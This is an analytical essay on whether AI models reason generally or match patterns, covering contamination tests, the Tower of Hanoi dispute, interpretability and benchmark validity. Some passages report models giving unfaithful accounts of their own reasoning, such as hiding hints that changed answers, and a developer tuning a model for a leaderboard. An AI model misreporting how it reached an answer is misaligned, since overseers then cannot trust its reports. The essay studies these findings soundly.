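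METR has tested judgement more directly by having models design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. METR's employees considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. But the models have clearly improved. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though its bar is presumably lower than being useful to its staff.

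In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) used this task to evaluate Opus 5.5, drawing the arguments from a dataset by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique for strength, correctness, clarity and several other qualities, and the task measures how closely a model's ratings match theirs. Experts can often agree on whether an objection to a moral theory works, even though nobody can look up whether the theory is true.

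One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique as worthless, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. However, Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

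Cooper and colleagues found that models that were more capable overall did better on the dataset, but that letting models reason at length before answering usually didn't help. If that is still true of newer models, extra reasoning helps much less with this kind of judgement than with mathematics. However, their experiments used models from 2025, and they noticed that Opus 4 often reached a wrong conclusion after very little real thought. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more carefully and avoid some of these errors.

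The hardest test of judgement so far is TASTE, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

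With 92 pairs, luck often moves a score by five points and occasionally by ten. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the old one, and the old one may have been only slightly better than chance. But luck is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the best model and humans.

### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI is.

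There is strong evidence of a large gap between the strongest models and human reasoners. If reasoning were a single ability that improved evenly, models that can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would notice when a token limit had ruined their experiment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of its own work, OpenAI reported that models could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

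Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because there is no common scale for proofs and research plans. Models have improved at designing evaluations over the past year. The best average on Epoch AI's work rose from 65% to 82% between its two rounds, but the rounds are too close together to establish a trend. TASTE shows no improvement. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

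### Why are models worse at open-ended work?

The most popular explanation is that RL needs rewards, which programs can easily provide only for checkable tasks. If this is right, progress should be fastest on the kinds of task that developers use for training, and slower on others, even if those are easy to check. Epoch AI found some evidence of this on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where the speed-up that came with reasoning models did not appear. A computer can score these problems, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

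Progress also differs among subjects where a machine can check the answers, such as math and software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Ease of checking can't explain this difference, which may come from what each company chose to train on.

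A rough check using TASTE suggests that disagreement among experts explains little of the models' poor performance. Suppose the 77% is how often two equally good experts agree with each other, and that they make mistakes independently. Each expert then picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with such an expert 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. Correcting for experts' mistakes therefore raises the model's score by only four points, still far below the experts' 87%. Disagreement is an even weaker explanation for errors like the token limit, which any careful researcher would recognise as a mistake.

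Judgement could also be a separate ability that doesn't improve with reasoning. TASTE scores have not risen with mathematical ability, and longer reasoning did little to improve the ratings of philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's results also fit this view. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the ECI but did no better on Epoch AI's own work. It also roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI but scored 17 points lower on that work.

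But judgement can't be entirely separate from general capability, because more capable models rated arguments better and newer ones design better evaluations. Fable 5.2's score also shows that developers can improve open-ended work considerably with current methods. Most likely, judgement improves with general capability, but slowly unless developers train for it, which is harder when no program can grade the results. Part of the remaining difference comes from the number of attempts, since a model usually submits only one research plan.

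### What can we infer about scaling?

The mathematical results are evidence against the view that pretraining, RL and long reasoning could never produce important new mathematics. The models didn't find these proofs in their training text, though they may have assembled them from familiar techniques. We can't infer how much of the improvement came from larger models, because developers changed many things at once. OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment.

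Claude's work on the zeta function in August is a useful exception because both attempts used the same unreleased model, so a larger model or more RL can't explain their different results. The first attempt tried 650 ideas and failed, while the second used a team of 60 subagents and succeeded. The difference could have come from more thinking compute, the way Claude divided the work, what it had learned from the first attempt, or Sumner's encouragement, which according to Anthropic seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. A developer could separate these causes by giving an older model the same prompts and the same number of subagents and tokens, then repeating the experiment on many problems.

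Human help is especially hard to measure. A mathematician who rules out one hopeless approach may save a model millions of tokens without leaving any trace in the final proof. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential or merely convenient. OpenAI's batch of 4,000 problems is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because the model mostly received one prompt per problem. But people still chose problems that were precise enough to state in a prompt. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, where choosing the problem is a large part of the work.

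The rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's tasks is just as hard to interpret. Fable 5.2 may be a larger model than Fable 5.1, or Anthropic may have improved its RL or trained it on more tasks like these. If size was the main cause, the next larger model should do better on many kinds of open-ended work. If Anthropic mostly trained on similar tasks, the gain may not extend far beyond them.

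## Do the models learn general procedures or match patterns in their training data?

Claude Fable 5.2 may have improved at Epoch AI's tasks because Anthropic trained it on similar work. Whether such training also helps with other work depends on what a model learns from it. The model could learn specific answers, templates that fit familiar problems, or procedures that work on any problem of a given kind.

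Suppose a model correctly answers that 3 boxes of 12 pencils hold 36 pencils. It may have memorized the question and its answer. It may have learned a template, such as multiplying the two numbers whenever a question mentions containers and contents. Or it may have learned to work out what a question describes and to multiply numbers of any size. Changing the problem would produce different results in each case.

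| What the model learned | Reworded problem | Enlarged problem | New kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Fails unless the wording stays close | Fails | Fails |
| A template | Succeeds if the usual cues remain and no extra detail misleads it | Succeeds near the sizes in its training data | Fails |
| A general procedure | Succeeds | Succeeds, apart from slips | Succeeds if the procedure applies |

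A model can combine all of these, for example by recalling that 3 × 12 is 36 while following a general method for a longer calculation. Slips also complicate the comparison, because someone who understands long multiplication will still get many products of twenty-digit numbers wrong. We therefore learn little from a failure on a larger problem until we know how often the solver slips on a single step.

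### Fresh and altered tests

The simplest way to check whether a model is recalling answers is to give it new problems of the same kind. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school maths word problems, so its questions may be in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests that they had memorised part of GSM8K. But the strongest models showed little or no gap, and even the others solved many of the new problems, which they could not have seen in training.

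For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Many models scored somewhat lower, although GPT-4o lost less than a point. Adding irrelevant facts lowered scores far more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. On problems like this, one small model lost about 65 points and OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5. This looks like pattern matching, but school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a careful reader might also wonder whether the smaller kiwis count.

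*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, tests models on harder mathematics by making small edits to 279 difficult competition problems. Some edits left the original method working, while others broke it. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² + 4x + 7. Completing the square gives (x + 2)² + 3, so the answer is 3. If an edit requires x to be at least zero, the same method still gives 3, but the right answer is 7. When the edits broke the method, o1-mini's score fell by 16 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 13. Some of the edited problems were harder than the originals, but the researchers also found that models sometimes used the old method without checking whether it still applied.

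Contamination can also distort research on RL. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. They thought training had strengthened the model's useful existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards still improved the model's score on these problems, but random rewards did not. This suggests that RL can produce real improvements, but that a higher score on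 one old test isn't enough to show them.

Developers have largely stopped reporting scores on school-level tests, because strong models get nearly everything right. Competitions with new questions are a better check on recent models. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have recalled the answers, although olympiad problems often need methods similar to those used in earlier ones.

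### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A month earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. They tested the models on puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules, partly because they distrusted ordinary mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse, perhaps because their training data contained the 2024 questions.

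The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the third peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

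Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, taking 25 samples from each model at each size. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and then fell to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the solution method. The researchers concluded that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

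Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test itself caused some of the failures. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, so the longest solutions could not fit within the 64,000-token limit. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote most of the reply, that Lawsen intended it as a joke, and that it contained many mistakes. But the objection about length is right for the largest stacks. In the table, "error rate for even odds" is the error rate per move that would give a model a 50% chance of a perfect solution if every move carried the same risk.

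| Disks | Moves | Error rate for even odds | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 45 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 1 in 370 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,500 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1 in 47,000 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.5 million | 10.5 million |

No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks within its token limit, but the moves for 8 disks fit easily, and Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no cut-off answers in its Hanoi experiments, so the token limit was not the main cause of failure there. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled at around 8 disks.

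In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that the models failed early. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it had been following the standard method with the same risk of error on each move, the number of disks should not have affected how soon it failed. The fall in reasoning tokens suggests that it may have tried to shorten its work on the larger puzzle.

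Lawsen also objected to how Apple scored a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds only three people, but Apple had counted every failure on these cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, but added that the models mostly failed once there were three or more pairs. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips.

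Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair case is much easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The smaller cases have no such repeating pattern, so the solver has to search. Gemini could evidently handle long solutions, but had trouble finding solutions that don't follow a simple pattern.

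Models do much better at the Tower of Hanoi if they can write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, likewise found that a model that had failed in text alone solved larger puzzles once it had tools. These results show that a model can produce the right procedure without being able to carry it out step by step in text, but the model may have learned the procedure from its training data rather than worked it out, since the program appears in many textbooks.

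### Slips, or a lack of understanding?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a procedure when they don't have to work it out themselves. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But the best of the open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the earlier totals, models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

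If models fail because of occasional slips, checking each step should solve the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asked for each move in several separate model calls, and chose among the answers by vote. The system made over a million moves without an error. For example, if each answer has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, a majority of eleven answers will be wrong about once in 12,000 votes. But voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

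*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found persistent mistakes of this kind in another of Apple's puzzles, in which a player swaps rows of red and blue checkers. The prompt described the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models got most steps right almost every time, but got a few steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, o4-mini usually miscounted a long row of identical checkers and returned a board with one checker missing, while GPT-5.2 added one. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never finished the puzzle by voting on single moves. It succeeded 76% of the time with a method that also made it plan several moves ahead and compared overlapping plans.

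Losing count of identical symbols is a weakness, but it is hardly evidence that o4-mini didn't understand the strategy. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty comes from quirks of the models rather than from the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, so both might do better at higher effort.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the cases and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but every model's accuracy fell sharply on some puzzles as the puzzles got larger. The researchers took this as a sign of pattern matching because they assumed that a model using a real procedure would get worse gradually. However, the sharp fall can't settle the question, because a model that follows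 a real procedure but makes occasional slips would also fail sharply on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If it got 99.9% of moves right, it would solve 77% of 8-disk puzzles, 36% of 10-disk puzzles and 2% of 12-disk puzzles.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem Apple described. He attributed the problem to a quirk in how developers trained older models. The article gives no test results to support his claim that it is gone. People are also less reliable at these puzzles than the original debate implied. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed Apple's result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi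 with 8 disks.

### What researchers find inside models

Different internal methods can produce the same answers, right or wrong, so some researchers examine the network itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it became almost perfect on the pairs that were not in its training data.

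By then, it was using trigonometry. The network represented each number a as an angle, wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combined the two angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right hour. It used several values of w at once to separate the right hour from its neighbours. This is a general procedure by any reasonable standard, and the network learned it only from examples. But its training was very unlike a large language model's, because it had one task and saw the same pairs thousands of times.

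In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts rather than just recalling a stored answer to the question.

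To add 36 and 59, one pathway in the model estimated the sum while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The last digit came from something like a memorised table, but the model used the same entry in very different texts, including ones where it had to work out a date. This method is somewhere between a template and a general procedure. Anthropic said that its tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the successful examples may not be typical.

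In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematics problems. For the model with 35 billion, the figures were 37% and zero. The most influential documents for a mathematics problem often showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many problems of that type. This is good evidence that the models weren't recalling the answers to the mathematics problems, but a model could learn either a template or a general procedure from a worked example.

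In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues found that models learned much more narrowly. They trained small models from scratch to transform short strings of letters, writing out each step. The models were perfect on strings and combinations of steps like those in training, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the test required a new combination or an unfamiliar transformation. Sometimes a model wrote plausible steps and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. A little extra training on the new cases fixed the failures, which suggests that the models had just learned one more pattern.

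Zhao had complete control over the training data, which nobody has with a commercial model. But the models were tiny and were trained on only a few kinds of transformation, so their training did little to favour learning anything more general. The network that learned clock addition also seemed only to memorise examples for most of its training. What a model learns seems to depend on the variety of its examples, how long it trains and whether a general method is easier to represent than a list of special cases.

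### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model's long written solution may not describe how it got its answer, so it isn't direct evidence that the model followed that procedure. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which wasn't the method it had used. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

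Reasoning models have a similar problem. Their written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

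The text may also contain steps that don't affect the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of leading open models had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal task. Researchers at New York University got small models to benefit from rows of dots in place of words, though this took special training.

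Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, writing intermediate text is like muttering to jog your memory, and it can help whether or not the words make sense. This would explain the useless steps, but it explains long calculations less well. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not keep a running total for four steps without writing out its reasoning, whereas R1, its reasoning version, could do so for more than 100. If a model needs an intermediate total and has nowhere else to keep it, the written number probably affects the answer.

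Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Outsiders usually can't check this for the most impressive results because, as Quanta Magazine notes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the company released a summary that two people had rewritten with another model's help.

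### What does a new proof rule out?

If nobody has ever proved a theorem, a model can't have memorised the proof. This applies to the Riemann hypothesis, whose computer-checked proof appeared in November 2026, and to the other famous problems that models settled that year. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, explained that the model had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about.

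A new proof may still recombine known methods, as Claude's August result on the zeta function did. Mathematicians also work this way, so recombination can be a form of reasoning, and it can require a great deal of judgement. If a proof needs five techniques out of a thousand, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose them, before deciding how they fit together. Claude tried 650 ideas before it succeeded, so it could not have been choosing blindly and must have learned something about which methods suit which problems.

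A correct proof doesn't show how reliable the model's knowledge is. The same proof could come from sound reasoning throughout, or from producing many plausible fragments and keeping those that survived checking. To tell which, we would need to know how often the model's individual steps were right before anyone checked them, and whether it could solve variants of the problem where the original method fails.

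### Does the gap shrink with scale?

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic both found that the gap in accuracy between familiar and altered problems is usually smaller for stronger models. This is partly an effect of high scores. Suppose one model gets 80% of familiar problems right and 60% of altered ones, and a later model gets 98% and 96%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 2, but both models make twice as many mistakes on altered problems as on familiar ones. To see whether the later model relies less on familiarity, researchers need altered problems hard enough that it often fails.

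Developers may also close the gap by training on the alterations. Once a puzzle becomes famous, explanations and practice versions of it spread across the internet. A 2026 model that solves the Tower of Hanoi may have become better at following long procedures, or may just have trained on more examples of the puzzle. Altered tests lose their value after publication for the same reason.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by generating random tasks of adjustable size. They tested five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. In one task, the models added up a list of numbers. Their accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the list grew, as we would expect if they followed a general procedure with a constant risk of a slip at each number. If they did, the smallest model slipped about once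 in 26 numbers and the largest about once in 364.

Larger models could therefore handle much longer lists, but list length grew more slowly than model size. Doubling the parameters let a model handle a list about 1.6 times as long, so handling a list twice as long took about 2.7 times the parameters. The models also differed in more than size, because DeepSeek had built the largest on Meta's Llama and the others on Qwen.

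A model that applies the wrong template should tend to repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again, while one that makes occasional slips should give different wrong answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and found that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as inconsistent or more so. On hard questions, these results fit slips better than a fixed template, although a model that is guessing would also give varied answers.

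## Do benchmark scores measure general intelligence?

Experiments with altered puzzles can show how a model solves one kind of problem. People who claim that AI is approaching human-level reasoning usually make a broader inference: they take a high benchmark score as evidence of ability on tasks outside the benchmark. This inference depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers want to measure. For example, a spelling test given over a bad phone line has low construct validity because it partly measures hearing.

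A test can also be valid for people but not for machines. A law exam is informative about graduates because someone who can interpret a difficult contract can nearly always remember what a client said yesterday and notice a missing page. The exam doesn't test those abilities because almost every candidate has them, but a language model might pass without them. GPT-6 Astra excels at advanced mathematics but ruined its own experiment by choosing a bad token limit, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

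Even for people, test scores are an imperfect guide to performance elsewhere. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores on tests of general mental ability correlate at about 0.31 with job performance, so they account for only about a tenth of the variation in it.

### How carefully do researchers build benchmarks?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down about 46,000 papers. Then 29 experts made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark. Reasoning was among the most common subjects.

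About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared models with people. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These checks matter because a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so another model's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

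Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38% reused questions from human exams or older sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward ones.

These percentages are rough, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be a good measure even if its designers never showed it. But readers who see a score for "reasoning" often have little evidence besides the name that it measures reasoning.

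### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

One response is to rely on many imperfect tests instead of one good one. If their faults differ, a model that does well on most of them probably has some real ability in common across them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea with a formula that Anson Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

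C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

For example, suppose two benchmarks both have α = 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model X scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its ability is 130. Model Y scores 88% on it, so its ability is 150. Y also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 160. Model Z took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 170. We can now compare X and Z, although they have no benchmark in common.

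A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 20 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because those values are arbitrary, a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more intelligent than GPT-5.

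The formula also explains why old tests stop being useful. On the easier benchmark, a model with an ability of 170 would score 98.2% and one with 180 would score 99.3%. A few faulty questions could hide the difference, so Epoch AI needs harder tests to tell strong models apart.

### What does a common factor show?

Rating each model's ability with a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that this is true of people, and they call the shared part of people's scores g, for general intelligence. In 2023, David Ilić analyzed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. However, many of those models were modified copies of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 unrelated models would.

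Other researchers have needed more than one factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ruan's study of public models also needed three factors. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that, after general capability, models differed most in "Claudiness". Models high on this factor, such as Anthropic's Claude, were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

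In the most direct test of what benchmarks measure, Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities and the benchmarks measure them well, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But rankings often agreed about as well across capabilities as within the same one.

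Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them using the ECI's formula without the slope α, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden results no better, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

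Some benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong thing. Developers often report a model's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, but BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format also produced more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject.

A common factor helps predict scores. If a new model beats its rivals on 20 tests, it will probably beat them on a 21st of a similar kind. But that doesn't mean the models have a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when people have many independent abilities and each test draws on a different sample of them.

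A common factor can arise even more simply in language models. Suppose a developer adds more mathematics and more medical text to the training data for each new model. The first model scores 40% in both subjects, the second 60% and the third 80%. The scores are perfectly correlated and one number summarises them, even if training on mathematics did not improve the medical scores. If the developer then adds only mathematics, the next model might score 95% in mathematics and 80% in medicine, and one number would no longer be enough to summarise both scores.

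To find out whether one ability supports another, researchers have to change one and measure the other. Cheng and colleagues did this by training models on mathematics, and found mixed results in other subjects. The ECI is therefore a good summary of performance on the kinds of tests it includes, but it doesn't measure general intelligence.

### When developers aim for the test

Developers change what they do once they start competing on a benchmark. In April 2025, Meta submitted a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version came second, and the publicly released version later came 32nd. Developers can also target a test more subtly by choosing training problems that resemble it, even if no test question has leaked. Outsiders usually can't tell when they have done so.

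Benchmarks also tend to use questions with definite answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks used exact match for at least part of their scoring, while 13% used human ratings. Developers can apply RL most easily to such questions, so benchmarks are concentrated on the tasks where we would expect models to improve fastest. Retiring solved tests, by contrast, can make models look worse, as it did in Epoch AI's trial on its own work.

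Direct comparisons with real work suggest that benchmark scores are better at ranking models by usefulness than at predicting how useful a model will be. In August 2025, METR reported giving 18 real programming tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, often because it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. In October 2025, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, although models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months earlier.

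Models have improved a great deal since then, but in the trial Hong described, even the two models with the highest ECI scores did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most AI benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has learned more efficiently, but their chess ratings would not show the difference.

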